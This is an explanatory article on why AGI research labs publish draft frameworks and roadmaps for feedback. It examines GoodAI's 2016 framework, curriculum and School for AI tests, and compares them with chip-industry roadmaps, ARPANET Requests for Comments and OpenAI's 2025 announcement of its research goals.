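# Public consultation on AGI research frameworks and roadmaps: why research labs publish drafts for scientific feedback

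## What a research framework, a roadmap and a consultation are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as most people. Some of the companies, university groups and individual researchers working towards it hold consultations on their research plans, in which they publish or circulate a draft and invite outsiders to criticise it while they can still change it. The clearest example comes from GoodAI, a company in Prague, which put two documents on the web "for public review" on 3 November 2016. One set out the principles behind the company's research, and the other listed the abilities its AI would have to acquire.

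GoodAI's documents mostly use the term "general AI" for AGI. In a footnote to *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence*, Rosa and Feyereisl (2016) explain human-level intelligence as a machine's ability to solve as many tasks as most humans can, at least as accurately, but concede that the term is vague and has no universal definition. They contrast general AI with narrow AI, which usually solves one specific problem and cannot transfer its skills to another domain, though they call this division "somewhat contrived". The vagueness matters in a consultation because a reader who comments on a plan for reaching AGI may understand AGI differently from the people who wrote the plan.

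### Frameworks and roadmaps

A research framework is a document that sets out the definitions, principles and assumptions behind a research programme. A research roadmap is an ordered or partly ordered list of the abilities or problems that the researchers expect to work through.

An example from Rosa and Feyereisl shows the difference. Suppose a newborn child has to learn to get to the airport. If she just tries things out, she will almost certainly fail, because there are too many possible actions to explore in a reasonable time. If her parents first teach her to crawl, then to walk and open doors, her chances improve, because she can use what she knows and has less to discover.

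A framework for this child's education would contain the general claims that intelligence is a search for solutions to problems, that a skill is anything that narrows the search, and that a learner does best by acquiring skills in sequence and reusing the earlier ones to acquire the later ones. GoodAI calls this last idea gradual learning. The roadmap would list the specific skills to learn, such as crawling, walking, opening doors and getting to the airport. The list may be only partly ordered. Walking comes after crawling, but the child could learn to read a departure board before or after she learns to open doors.

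Critics of the two documents would also argue about different things. Someone who thinks the child could learn the whole journey at once, by imitation, disagrees with the framework, and if that critic is right, reordering the list will not help. Someone who points out that some infants walk without ever having crawled has found a mistake in the roadmap, which the parents can fix by striking out one line.

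Real documents are less tidy than this. Rosa (2016), in *GoodAI One Year Later*, called the framework a systematic method for designing roadmaps, which suggests that the principles come first and the list follows from them. But according to Rosa (2015), in *GoodAI – R&D Roadmap – Preview*, GoodAI's team began its early roadmap work with a set of simple game environments, worked out which abilities an AI would need to do well in them, and turned those abilities into a list of requirements, including one-shot learning (learning from a single example). The framework also includes a list of "next steps" for the whole research community, which is already a small roadmap.

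### Roadmaps in industry and in AGI research

Industry had used roadmaps for decades before GoodAI wrote one. Gruetzemacher and Paradice explain in *Toward Mapping the Paths to AGI* that companies and consortia draw them up mainly to decide where to invest, but also to set targets and spot obstacles early. The semiconductor industry's roadmap is the standard example. The engineers' association IEEE, in *What is the IRDS?*, traces it to 1991, when the American chip industry decided to write a 200-page document on all aspects of its business. Between 1998 and 2015, experts from Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States produced an international version.

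The method starts from a trend that the whole industry wants to continue. The best-known such trend is Moore's Law, which holds that the number of components on a chip doubles every 24 months. *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2003), or ITRS, is built around the question of which technical capabilities the industry had to develop to stay on Moore's Law and related trends, including a fall of about 25% a year in the cost of each function. Working groups with 936 participants divided the question by field, such as lithography, packaging and testing, and filled in tables of near-term and long-term targets over a 15-year horizon.

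Some of those targets could not be met at the time of writing. An earlier edition of the ITRS marked such entries in red, with the legend "Manufacturable solutions are not known", and most of the red areas fell within the next five years. A supplier or a university laboratory could therefore see which number the industry needed, by when, and that nobody yet knew how to manufacture it. The 2003 edition also included speculative alternatives to existing chip technology in a chapter on emerging devices. It stated that it endorsed none of them and accepted that some would not work.

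Even this agreement was temporary. In July 2016 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body for American chip makers, announced the last edition in *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors Examines Next 15 Years of Chip Innovation* and explained that industry leaders wanted new ways to meet changing research needs. IEEE had started a broader successor two months earlier, and its *IRDS Roadmap* page lists a 2025 update.

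Unlike AGI researchers, the chip industry had standard measurements and, for a long time, a known route, which was to make the features on a chip smaller. Gruetzemacher and Paradice argue that AGI probably has many routes. The organisers of a 2009 workshop had hoped to draw a road to AGI but ended up with something more like a mountain range, where nobody at the bottom can tell which way up is easiest. Gruetzemacher and Paradice propose replacing the single line with a lattice of connected paths, which 15 to 20 experts build over four half-day sessions. The lattice has one layer for technologies and another for milestones. The experts work forward from present technology and backward from different visions of AGI until the two halves meet.

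Researchers have not settled how to build AGI or how to tell when they have built it, and the second problem affects every milestone along the way. In *Consolidating the Search for General AI*, a position paper for the 2016 NIPS machine-learning conference, Rosa and Feyereisl write that some problems researchers regard as solved, including chess and checkers, remain open on GoodAI's roadmap. GoodAI wants a system that solves them by building on what it learned from simpler problems, so a program that plays superb chess but has learned nothing else does not qualify. Another laboratory could reasonably count chess as solved, whereas two chip makers who measure the same wire should get the same width. Rosa and Feyereisl also ask the research community for a "task theory", a way to measure how complex a learning task is. Without one, the order of the items on an AGI roadmap is partly guesswork.

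A single laboratory's AGI roadmap is therefore closer to a hypothesis than to an industry plan. The contributors to the chip roadmap reached a consensus before publishing it, whereas a laboratory that publishes an AGI roadmap for comment does not yet know whether anyone outside agrees with it.

### Reviewing a plan

Scientists are used to peer review, in which a journal sends a finished study to other specialists, who check whether the methods and data support the conclusions. The reviewers can ask for corrections or further experiments, or advise the journal to reject the paper, but their feedback comes too late to keep the researchers from spending years on a bad question.

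Because a framework or roadmap has no data to check, reviewers ask whether the definitions are clear and consistent, whether the programme needs every ability on the list and has left none out, whether the order makes sense, and how anyone would know that the programme had reached a milestone. Reviewers may also know that another group tried the same thing and failed, and telling the laboratory so is perhaps the most useful comment they can make. Early feedback helps because a laboratory that learns in its first year that a milestone is a dead end can still spend the money on something else.

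The drawback is that there may be nothing to settle a disagreement. A reader commented on Rosa's blog that a famous roboticist had assessed GoodAI's roadmap in an essay. Rosa replied in April 2018 that the essay had good arguments but wrong conclusions, and was of little practical use for AGI research. He may have been right, but no experiment had settled the matter, and he was judging a criticism of his own plan. Grant reviewers also judge plans, but a funder weighs their reports and can refuse the money. In a consultation, the authors usually decide which criticisms count, so it matters what they have promised to do with the comments.

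Authors can collect feedback in four main ways, which differ in what they usually oblige authors to do. The last column of the table lists these obligations, though particular authors may promise more.

| Method | Who may answer | By when | What the authors owe in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open invitation | Anyone | Usually no deadline | Usually nothing, not even a reply |
| Invited review | People whom the authors choose | A date the authors arrange with the reviewers, often before publication | A serious reading of each review, and normally an acknowledgement |
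| Comment period | Anyone, or a group that the authors define | A fixed closing date | To keep the draft open until that date and consider what arrives in time |
| Prize | Anyone who enters under the rules | The deadline for entries | Judging by the announced rules, and the prize money if an entry earns it |

A prize differs somewhat from the other methods because the organisers ask for work as well as opinions. After its consultation, GoodAI ran a contest to build AI systems capable of gradual learning, which lasted from February to August 2017. *Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge* (Rosa, 2017) reports that more than 500 people from 56 countries registered, but only 13 submissions arrived. No system solved all the test tasks and the jury named no winner, but GoodAI divided a $7,000 prize for the best idea among the four finalists. The work required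 probably explains much of the drop from 500 to 13, since one finalist put in over 150 hours of evenings and weekends, while a comment takes an afternoon to write. The contest gave GoodAI submissions it could run and test, which a comment on a roadmap seldom provides.

### GoodAI and its release of November 2016

Marek Rosa founded GoodAI with $10 million of his own money, which he had made from computer games. He runs Keen Software House, the studio behind *Space Engineers*. The game had sold over a million copies by the time GamesIndustry.biz reported GoodAI's launch in *Space Engineers dev launches AI spinoff*. GoodAI began as a research project inside the studio in January 2014, and Rosa announced it publicly in July 2015. A year later, he described its mission as developing general AI "as fast as possible" to help humanity and understand the universe.

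GoodAI was a small laboratory, though accounts of its size differ. Rosa wrote in August 2016 that the team had grown to 30 researchers, while GoodAI's *About* page gives 20 researchers, scientists and programmers for the same month. Rosa was still paying for all of it. In an interview for AI Business' *Marek Rosa and GoodAI* (2016), he said that this funding let the company do basic research without pressure to release a product within a year or two. GoodAI could therefore spend months on its roadmap, which Rosa said had started almost as a side project but had been the company's main work for the past year.

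The documents took longer than Rosa expected. In December 2015 he promised a roadmap "in the coming weeks" that would cover only the next few months of work on a first-stage system. By July 2016 he was talking about a version 0.1 in two or three months, and about a list of skills that would lead all the way to human-level intelligence.

GoodAI released the first public versions of its framework and roadmap on 3 November 2016, and Rosa (2016) announced them in *GoodAI Framework + R&D Roadmap Now Available for Public Review*. The framework describes how the company understands intelligence and how one might study and test an AI's skills. The roadmap lists in order the skills that the company's AI would need to reach human level, some of them built in and others learned. GoodAI (2016) posted a short notice on its website the same day. The company's later *Research roadmap* page dates the older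 roadmap to 2017, but this appears to be a mistake, since both announcements are dated November 2016. Rosa described the documents as early-stage work in progress and asked AI researchers, other scientists and the general public for their views. He gave an email address for replies and set no deadline.

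## What GoodAI put out for review in 2016

In November 2016, GoodAI put out two documents for review, a framework and a roadmap. The framework is an illustrated essay with a glossary, a section of self-criticism and a list of next steps. *GoodAI Agent Development Roadmap* has seven named authors and also appears as a large diagram in the framework's appendix.

Rosa and Feyereisl wrote the framework for the general public as well as for researchers. They take the blame for anything a reader finds unclear and ask to hear about it. They describe a method, borrowed from Bertrand Russell, of starting with vague but roughly right ideas and refining them into clear definitions, and they place their own document near the beginning of that process. A reviewer who complained that a term was vague would therefore have told GoodAI little it didn't already know. Showing where the vagueness affected what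 the company should do next was more useful.

### Intelligence as search

Rosa and Feyereisl hold that intelligence is a search for solutions. On this view, an intelligent agent should find the best available solution quickly and with few resources. The limits on time, memory and energy matter because an agent without them could try every possible solution.

An agent has far fewer sequences to search if it learns a task in parts. Suppose a task takes ten moves and the agent can choose among ten actions at each move, which gives 10<sup>10</sup>, or ten billion, possible sequences. If the agent learns the first five moves as one task and the last five as another, it has to search 10<sup>5</sup> sequences twice, or 200,000 in all, which is 50,000 times fewer. But someone has to tell the agent when it has reached the halfway point, and that point has to lie on the way to a good solution. If the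 best solution doesn't pass through that point, the agent will miss it.

GoodAI calls this kind of shortcut a skill. Rosa and Feyereisl add in their definition that a skill should diversify the search as well as narrow it. Their synonyms for "skill" include "ability", "heuristic", "behavior", "strategy", "solution", "algorithm" and "trick". Detecting an edge in a picture and understanding language are both skills.

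This definition is so wide that it is hard to contradict. Any agent that solves a problem faster than blind trial and error has a skill by definition, so no experiment could show that intelligence consists of anything else. Narrowing a search also conflicts with diversifying it, and the definition does not specify how much of each a skill needs. In their position paper for the NIPS conference, Rosa and Feyereisl define a skill differently, as an agent's ability to complete a task. An agent that has memorised one answer can complete a task without being any better at searching for other answers. A test can show that the agent completed the task, but showing that anything narrowed the search takes further work.

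The scope of the theory also differs between the framework's main text and its glossary. In the main text, most solvable problems are search problems, while the glossary assumes that all problems are. A reviewer could ask about this difference, since some problems, such as deciding which goals are worth pursuing, have no agreed standard for recognising a solution.

Rosa and Feyereisl accept that a skill is also a bias, which helps with some problems and may hinder with others. They suggest there may be no single best way to educate an AI, because no learning method beats any other on average over all possible problems (the "no free lunch" theorem). They hope to avoid this limit by aiming for human-level ability, since people deal with only some of the logically possible problems.

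Rosa and Feyereisl suggest comparing two agents' intelligence by how complex and general the problems are that each can solve, or by how efficiently each uses its skills, for instance how many examples and how much computation it needs. Researchers can already measure which of two systems understands speech better, but they admit that it is still unclear how to evaluate a general AI. Rosa and Feyereisl were looking for better measures in several branches of mathematics. One candidate was Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. It would give each task a number, but no general procedure can compute it, so researchers would have to estimate it.

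### Built-in skills, learned skills and the teacher

Rosa and Feyereisl use the term "intrinsic" for skills that programmers build into the AI. They compare these skills to what evolution gave humans, who are born with a few very general predispositions and learn most of what they know from parents and society. The researchers' job is to identify the essential skills and find the most efficient way to transfer each one, by programming or by teaching. GoodAI planned to divide its team accordingly, with a research group to build skills into the AI and a school group to design lessons.

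The lessons would be gradual, and a teacher would guide them by deciding what the system learns next. According to Rosa and Feyereisl, a system that learns gradually can start small and grow as the problems get harder, and it has to adjust only a few new parameters at each step. They also say that no one has to specify one overall objective at the start, just as parents can teach a child to walk and open doors without knowing that she will later need to get to the airport or become a dentist.

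GoodAI also counts it as an advantage that once the system has a skill, it no longer matters how long the skill took to find. That time does matter when choosing between gradual and direct training. If the earlier skills take *C* exercises to teach and save *S* exercises on each later task, gradual training needs fewer exercises overall only when more than *C*/*S* later tasks use those skills. GoodAI expected its AI to need thousands or millions of learned skills in a particular domain, so gradual training may well need fewer, but the framework doesn't include an estimate of *C* or *S*.

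The argument from safety is more doubtful. Rosa and Feyereisl argue that a system with a stock of taught skills is more likely to use them than to discover a harmful strategy, just as a child who can already walk will probably walk to the airport rather than try to invent flying. That holds only if harmful strategies are further from the taught skills than useful ones are, and a child who can walk and open doors can also walk out into traffic. Later in the framework, they use the same example against their own approach, noting that flying might be the better way to travel but the child may never discover it because she will always walk.

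### The three roadmaps and the order of skills

GoodAI divided its plan for reaching general AI into an architecture roadmap, which covers the system's intrinsic skills and design, and a curriculum roadmap, which covers its learned skills. A separate safety or "futuristic" roadmap was to cover humanity's safety and the years before and after general AI.

The company described this division in several ways. The framework has three parts according to its text and four according to the caption of its overview diagram. In August 2016 Rosa had split the research roadmap into a map of open problems and a map of known and proposed solutions, and GoodAI's *Roadmap* page still describes the old document that way. In the release announcement, Rosa called the roadmap's two parts architecture and curricula.

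GoodAI did not put its safety roadmap out for review. Rosa had written in August that the company's AI Safety team was working on it. The framework describes the subjects the roadmap would cover, from the economy to ethics, but doesn't list its steps. The framework's table of development stages also includes no safety conditions that the system must meet before moving to the next stage, so reviewers could say little about whether the safety work would come in time.

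Both research roadmaps are only partially ordered, so two teams can work at the same time on skills that do not depend on each other. Rosa and Feyereisl based the ordering on Jean Piaget's account of how children develop, and added that other hierarchies might offer further insights. A reviewer could fairly ask why software, which has neither a child's body nor brain, should learn skills in the same order as a child.

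It is also unclear how strict the order is. Rosa and Feyereisl write in the framework that researchers "cannot" skip to a skill in the middle of the roadmap, but in the position paper they write that researchers "shouldn't", because the agent might lose the benefit of reusing what it knows. If skipping is impossible, a single agent that acquires a later skill without the earlier one would prove the roadmap wrong, but if skipping is merely inefficient, researchers would also have to compare the resources needed to learn the later skill with and without the earlier one.

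The whole plan follows five stages of development. The last column of the table gives the question a reviewer would need to answer before deciding whether a system had reached each stage.

| Stage | What the AI has or does | Where feedback comes from | What is left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing yet, as nobody has written any code | Nowhere | What has to be ready before coding starts |
| 1 | A few general built-in skills, including the capacity to learn gradually and to reuse skills | Nowhere, as learning has not begun | How to tell that the capacity is there |
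| 2 | Simple general skills, a simple language and some idea of how the world works | An error signal from the teacher | How many skills are enough, and at what level |
| 3 | Complex and specialised skills, full communication with the teacher, and exploration of its own | Mostly language | How seldom the system may still need the error signal |
| 4 | Skills for as many tasks as most humans can do, and continued self-improvement | People set goals, and the AI studies in its free time | Which tasks to compare |

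Stage 1 may be the hardest, even though the AI has not yet learned anything. The system must already be able to learn gradually, which Rosa and Feyereisl call a very difficult problem because researchers do not know what knowledge a system should transfer between tasks, or when, or how. GoodAI could not confirm that it had reached stage 1 without watching the system learn, which is stage 2.

### Anomaly detection, from definition to test

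The framework's glossary distinguishes a skill from a learning task, which is a problem that helps an agent acquire the skill or helps a teacher verify it. In Rosa and Feyereisl's example, the skill is anomaly detection, and the task is to detect a structure that does not conform to the expected one. Rosa had already included a similar ability, learning to detect "a new/changed pattern", among the requirements for a first-stage system in his December 2015 preview.

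GoodAI's definition leaves unclear whether "expected" refers to what the agent expects, based on what it has seen, or what the teacher who designed the scene expects. Cloudera Fast Forward's *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2020) opens with Hawkins's 1980 definition of an outlier as an observation that differs so much from the others that one suspects a different mechanism produced it. By that standard, a red square is an anomaly among blue squares but not among red ones, so the agent has to see some squares before it can answer. An agent that has seen only three blue squares has good reason to report a green one, even if the teacher thinks colour is irrelevant.

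Four weeks after the roadmap came out, *GoodAI Releases School for AI* (Rosa, 2016) announced a training and testing environment with lessons based on the roadmap. The lessons taught basic skills such as object detection, colour classification and path finding. Rosa invited readers to write their own learning tasks.

GoodAI's *School for AI* documentation explains that a learning task consists of many exercises of the same kind. If the task is to add small numbers, one exercise might be "5+6=?". Another example task, detecting changes in a scene, is close to anomaly detection. The agent sees the scene through a large, low-resolution view and a small, sharp one that it can move. Whoever writes a task has to specify what each exercise contains, how many difficulty levels there are, what counts as success in an exercise, and when the agent has passed the whole task.

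These choices define the skill more precisely than the glossary does, and they may also change it. If the designer shows the agent a room twice and asks whether anything is different, the agent has to compare two moments. To detect an anomaly, it has to compare one scene with what is usual. A door that opens every morning is a change but hardly an anomaly. A reviewer might reasonably advise GoodAI to split the item in two.

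Rosa and Feyereisl order a curriculum by how complex the skills are and how they depend on each other. On that principle, anomaly detection should come after some ability to remember earlier scenes and tell objects apart, and probably before efficient exploration, since noticing what is unusual helps an agent explore. It is less clear whether colour classification should come before or after anomaly detection. An agent that can sort objects by colour already has an expectation against which a red square stands out, but an agent can also notice that one square differs from the rest before it knows any colours, so colours could be taught later.

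GoodAI could settle this by teaching some agents in one order and some in the other, and counting the exercises each group needs. The result might hold for only one architecture, though, and Rosa and Feyereisl ask what happens if differently built agents discover skills in different orders. GoodAI can't use complexity to choose the order until someone can measure it. In the position paper, Rosa and Feyereisl name assessing the complexity of tasks and determining their order as central problems for any curriculum. They suggest that visual tasks at least have a natural progression, from simple patterns to complicated ones. Such a progression may be harder to find in an environment such as CommAI-env, where the agent receives only messages from a teacher. The visual progression would help a designer set the levels within anomaly detection, but it would not show whether colours come first.

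By default, an agent passes one of GoodAI's learning tasks when it chooses the correct behaviour 20 times in a row within a limited number of exercises. If half the scenes contain an anomaly, an agent that guesses has about one chance in a million of getting its first 20 right. But anomalies are usually rare. If only 5% of scenes contain one, an agent that always answers "nothing unusual" is right 95% of the time. Its chance of getting the first 20 right is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%, and on average it will complete a run of 20 after about 36 exercises without having detected anything. Cloudera Fast Forward used the heading "Accuracy Is Not Enough" for the section of its report on evaluating anomaly-detection systems.

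A designer can avoid this trap by showing equal numbers of normal and abnormal scenes, or by changing the pass mark in the software. It is harder to tell whether the agent learned gradually. School for AI does not separate training from testing, but its environments generate fresh exercises, so the agent cannot just memorise a fixed set. A pass shows only that the agent can do the task, and GoodAI also wanted the agent to learn it faster because of what it already knew. To check that, a researcher would have to give the same task to an untaught copy of the agent and compare the two. The default test did not include this comparison, although it was possible because the software displays how many steps an agent has spent on each task.

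Now suppose the agent fails. Rosa and Feyereisl turn the unsolved task into a research problem, meaning something that the researchers, and not the agent, have to work out. The solution can take at least one of three forms:

- The researchers change the architecture so that it can do the task. A programmer might add a routine that subtracts one image of the room from the next and reports any difference, which gives the agent a new intrinsic skill.
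- They change the architecture so that it can learn to do the task, for instance by enabling the agent to form a picture of what rooms usually look like.
- They leave the architecture alone and change the curriculum, perhaps by adding easier lessons in which a single object disappears from an empty floor.

The subtraction routine might pass the simplest version of the task the same afternoon, then fail as soon as the agent moved and the whole image shifted. The glossary requires an intrinsic skill to solve a general class of problems, but gives no measure of how general is general enough. Rosa and Feyereisl also say that a good curriculum gets the AI to the desired state as quickly as possible, with as few hard-coded skills as possible. The routine saves time but adds a hard-coded skill, and they do not explain how to weigh one against the other.

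### GoodAI's criticism of its own plan

In the release announcement, Rosa wrote that GoodAI could distribute the roadmap's open problems to other researchers and even to hobbyists. But in the framework's "Critical review", Rosa and Feyereisl concede that these problems "may be more difficult to distribute to the scientific community than we think". This difficulty would have been another obstacle for an outside laboratory that wanted to help with anomaly detection.

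Unlike most open problems, GoodAI's do not stand on their own, as the chess example showed. An outside laboratory's anomaly detector, however good, would not count as a solution unless it used skills the agent had acquired earlier. To build such a detector, the laboratory might need the agent itself. Rosa and Feyereisl acknowledge that GoodAI might have to give an external researcher its current AI implementation.

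This admission undermines one of the plan's main attractions, that many groups could share the work. According to GoodAI's *Brain Simulator* page, anyone with the right graphics card and 64-bit Windows could download the platform on which School for AI runs. They got the learning environment and the lessons but had to supply their own agent. An outsider could teach a new agent from the first lesson, but might then run into another problem that Rosa and Feyereisl list, which is that different groups' solutions may be impossible to compare or combine unless they share a common representation. GoodAI hoped that a proposed institute would find a common representation for roadmaps. Alternatively, the company could have specified exactly which earlier skills an agent needed and how well it had to perform them, so that outsiders could build a substitute, but this would have required the missing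 measures.

The review also covers the risk that teaching might demand more supervision than GoodAI could provide. If the researchers keep changing the curriculum to suit the agent, they may end up in what Rosa and Feyereisl call an "incestuous circle", and the two wonder whether developing several agents in parallel would help. The researchers also have no guarantee that the AI will keep working properly once the teacher stops giving it rewards, as the later stages require. It might "descend into chaos" or become unable to solve any meaningful task.

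The list is candid, and several of its items are more damaging than anything a casual reader would raise. Most of them concern the difficulty of carrying out the plan. Rosa and Feyereisl say that researchers must answer these problems to support or refute their approach, but they don't say what result would refute it, and they never ask whether search is the right way to think about intelligence. They also don't rank the problems, although many of them stem from the lack of a working mathematical theory. Without one, they write, it may be difficult to measure how complex a task is or to find criteria for evaluating a solution.

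### Whether a reader could answer the draft

A draft plan is open to useful criticism if a critic can show that a particular claim is wrong and the authors can then tell what to change. To make this possible, the draft needs to define its terms, state its dependencies, include tests and list its known weaknesses.

GoodAI defined its main terms, but its definition of a skill is too wide to exclude much. The names of individual skills could also puzzle readers, and it is hard to agree with or object to an item without knowing what it covers. On the day of the release, a reader named Lukas Sekerak commented in Slovak under Rosa's announcement, asking about "Advanced mirroring of humans", apparently an item on the roadmap. He wanted to know whether GoodAI planned to work on how an AI could understand or simulate human feelings.

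The dependencies between skills were more promising. Each one amounts to a claim that learning one skill helps with another, which any laboratory could test with two groups of agents. GoodAI only needed to say whether it meant the earlier skill was necessary or just useful.

The draft was weakest on tests. Rosa and Feyereisl promised a separate "workflow" document on how to choose problems for a curriculum, notice missing ones and evaluate an agent's solution. Reviewers would most want to discuss these questions, but the document was not due until 2017. School for AI gave a pass mark for some basic skills in December, but the five stages had none.

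The self-criticism was the best part of the draft, because it showed outsiders where GoodAI most needed help. They could also dispute the company's general approach and suggest missing skills, but the draft contained few claims they could prove wrong. GoodAI could have made the roadmap much easier to check by including predictions that critics could test with the software it released in December. For example, it could have predicted that an agent would learn anomaly detection in half as many exercises after passing object detection and colour classification as an untaught copy would.

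## The reasons for publishing an unfinished plan

GoodAI explained twice why it published its plans early. In the November 2016 announcement, Rosa wrote that the company hoped to open a conversation about general AI, persuade others that "big picture thinking" matters, and increase transparency and cooperation among AI researchers. In its roadmap for 2021 and 2022, GoodAI (2021) reasoned that openness keeps people informed, informed people collaborate, and collaboration eventually creates a community, which the company thought it needed to build the AI it wanted.

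Neither list mentions finding mistakes, although the 2016 framework does. Most of the listed aims, such as attracting collaborators, winning trust or committing to a goal, require people to read the plan but not to comment on it. A laboratory does need replies to find its errors and to agree on terms with other groups, so these reasons best justify a consultation.

### Finding errors early

Rosa and Feyereisl admit that many parts of their plan are missing, but feel that "it is better to engage with the community sooner rather than later". They expect feedback to help them judge whether they have defined a skill well enough, whether the ordering of their curricula is rich enough, and how their approach is better than others.

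The argument assumes that the draft contains errors the lab has missed, that some readers can see them, that those readers will bother to report them, and that correcting them takes less work now than later. The first assumption is safe for any long plan, but the last depends on the error. GoodAI could have moved a lesson in its curriculum in an afternoon. But if a critic had convinced the company that intelligence is not a search, it would have lost nearly three years of work, going back to January 2014.

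The more people read a draft, the more likely it is that someone will find and report an error. Suppose each reader independently has a 2% chance of finding and reporting a particular flaw. The chance that at least one of *n* readers reports it is 1 − 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 8% for 4 readers, 64% for 50 and 90% for 114.

Readers of AGI roadmaps are not independent, though, because many have read the same papers and share the same assumptions. Suppose none of them can see half of the possible flaws, and each has a 4% chance of reporting any given flaw in the other half. The average chance per reader is still 2%, but on average the group will report fewer of the flaws than independent readers would.

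| Readers | Chance of finding a flaw if readers are independent | Chance if they share blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 8% |
| 50 | 64% | 44% |
| 100 | 87% | 49% |
| 200 | 98% | 50% |

When readers share blind spots, the second fifty add less than six percentage points. A single outsider with a one-in-eight chance of noticing the hidden flaws adds more. For GoodAI, that outsider might have been a teacher or a child psychologist, since the company based the order of its skills on a theory of child development.

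The numbers also don't include mistaken objections. If 50 readers each send two, the authors have to answer or ignore 100 of them, and they may ignore the correct objection too.

### Rough notes and polished ones

Some designers of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, thought a document could be too polished to attract criticism. In *Documentation conventions*, Crocker (1969) set rules for a series of notes headed "Request for Comments", in which a small working group discussed the software that would connect their computers to the network. The notes were to be "timely rather than polished". A note could be as short as one sentence, and it could present a philosophical position without examples, a technique without background, or a question without an attempted answer.

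Crocker gave two reasons for the rule. People tend to treat anything in writing as authoritative, and he wanted readers to discuss and dispute ideas that were far from authoritative. People also hesitate to publish unpolished work, and he wanted to make it easier for them to share ideas that might be wrong.

Crocker offered no evidence that rough notes attract more comments, and his group had advantages that an AGI laboratory lacks. Each note went to only six people, including him. The other five worked at sites that were going to join the network, at the company building it or at the agency paying for it, so an error in a note would sooner or later cause trouble for them. If each of the five had a 30% chance of reporting a flaw, at least one of them would report it 83% of the time. It would take about 88 of the casual readers in the earlier illustration to do as well.

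When the Network Working Group revised its rules in July 1969, its *Documentation conventions* (1969) kept the sentence about polish. By then the group's membership list had grown from five people at three institutions to seven people at five. The open rules may have helped, but the network was also expanding, and new sites had to send someone.

GoodAI followed only part of this advice. Rosa and Feyereisl warn readers that their ideas are vague and unfinished, but the framework looks like a book, with a glossary, notes in wide margins and the words "First printing" near the front. A reader could mistake it for a settled position. Under Crocker's rules, GoodAI could instead have sent out a rough but specific one-line question, such as whether an agent should learn colours before it learns to detect anomalies. Someone who had tried it could have answered in five minutes.

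### Agreeing on terms

Rosa and Feyereisl hoped their framework would become "a common language that everyone can understand". The argument for a common language is that research groups use different words for the same thing, or the same word for different things, and so cannot compare their results. If they discuss a draft early, they can agree on terms before each group has built its papers and software around its own.

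GoodAI's 2021 roadmap contains a good example of the problem. It distinguishes two ways an agent can reuse a skill. A compositional skill is part of other skills, which stop working without it. A transformational skill only helps the agent learn other skills. Reading is transformational, because a chemist who lost the ability to read would still know chemistry.

Two laboratories could both report that their agents reuse skills but mean different things by it. Each could delete an earlier skill and test whether the later one still works without it. The 2016 framework had no separate terms for later skills that still need the earlier one and those that don't, so it would have been useful for a reader to ask which GoodAI meant.

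The groups often disagree about how to build AGI, whereas the argument assumes they disagree mainly about words. A researcher who expects a single large network to learn its abilities from a large amount of text, without any curriculum, has little use for a better definition of a learning task. Rosa and Feyereisl concede that their ideas may not be compatible with those of other groups, and that cooperation may be limited unless GoodAI adapts in response to feedback. This concession matters because a company that offers its own vocabulary as the common language otherwise asks everyone else to adapt.

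### Dividing the work and finding people to do it

If research groups agree on what the problems are, they can divide them up, as GoodAI hoped to do with the open problems on its roadmap. Publishing early lets researchers consider these problems when they choose their projects, which they do months or years ahead.

Handing out problems to outside researchers works only if the problems are separable, someone outside wants to solve them, and someone can put the solutions together. GoodAI's doubts about doing this apply more to some of its problems than to others. In an appendix on how they would organise their team, Rosa and Feyereisl name the groups working on lessons and on safety as the best places for outside collaborators. That seems right for lessons at least, because a teacher can write an exercise without knowing how the pupil's brain works.

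They say less about why an outsider would want to help. A university researcher has to publish, win grants and help students finish their theses, and solving a problem on another laboratory's list may not help much with any of these. GoodAI's answer by 2021 was to pay outside researchers. Its roadmap that year listed nine research grants, one of them still to be announced, and matched the projects to four properties the company wanted its agent to have. One was open-endedness, the ability to keep inventing and pursuing new goals. For this, Lisa Soros was to build an artificial chemistry in which reactions between molecules keep producing new molecules, while Tomas Mikolov looked for a simpler way to make programs behave in novel ways.

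The 2021 arrangement avoided much of the earlier difficulty. Soros was pursuing her own question and could work on her chemistry without GoodAI's agent. The roadmap was meant to describe how such projects fitted together, which GoodAI gave as one reason for publishing it. GoodAI also said it was still looking for collaborators.

A published plan can attract people in a way that an advertisement cannot, because it shows them what they would be working on and lets them judge whether they believe in it. Hiring is not on either of GoodAI's lists of reasons, but a laboratory of 20 or 30 people had an obvious interest in it. Mikolov had written a roadmap himself, which Rosa and Feyereisl described in 2016 as one of the more complete frameworks for building intelligent machines. Five years later he held one of GoodAI's grants. The roadmaps may not have brought Mikolov and GoodAI together, but they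 made it easy to see what the two had in common.

Attracting people who believe in the plan makes it harder to find errors in it. GoodAI thanked its grant recipients for their comments on the 2021 roadmap. They knew the technical problems well, so each probably had a much better than 2% chance of spotting a practical flaw. But they had applied to work on GoodAI's principles and the company was funding them, so they were unlikely to tell it that the principles were wrong. A laboratory that also wants criticism of its principles has to seek out some readers who would never apply for its grants.

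### Binding oneself in public

A laboratory that says what it will do, and by when, makes it easier for others to notice if it fails. This might make the researchers try harder, and should at least make it difficult for them to claim later that they meant something else. But this can work only if the goal is specific enough that the laboratory could clearly fail to meet it, outsiders can tell whether it has, and failure has consequences for the laboratory.

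GoodAI committed itself to very little. Its framework gave dates in the first half of 2017 for starting the roadmap institute and the contest on gradual learning, but none for the five stages on the way to general AI. The contest opened that February. In 2021 GoodAI warned readers that its agenda could change as it learned more.

In a livestream on 28 October 2025, OpenAI announced that by September 2026 it aimed to have AI research "interns" that would speed up its researchers, and by March 2028 a fully automated AI researcher (OpenAI, 2025). Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, called this a "somewhat unusual step of sharing our internal goals". Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the company thought describing its plans was in the public interest. He also thought it was more useful to define an automated researcher and give a date for it than to try to satisfy everyone with a definition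 of AGI.

These are reasons for informing the public, not for holding the company to its word. Both men left room for failure. Pachocki said the dates might be quite wrong, and Altman added, "We have set goals and missed them miserably before."

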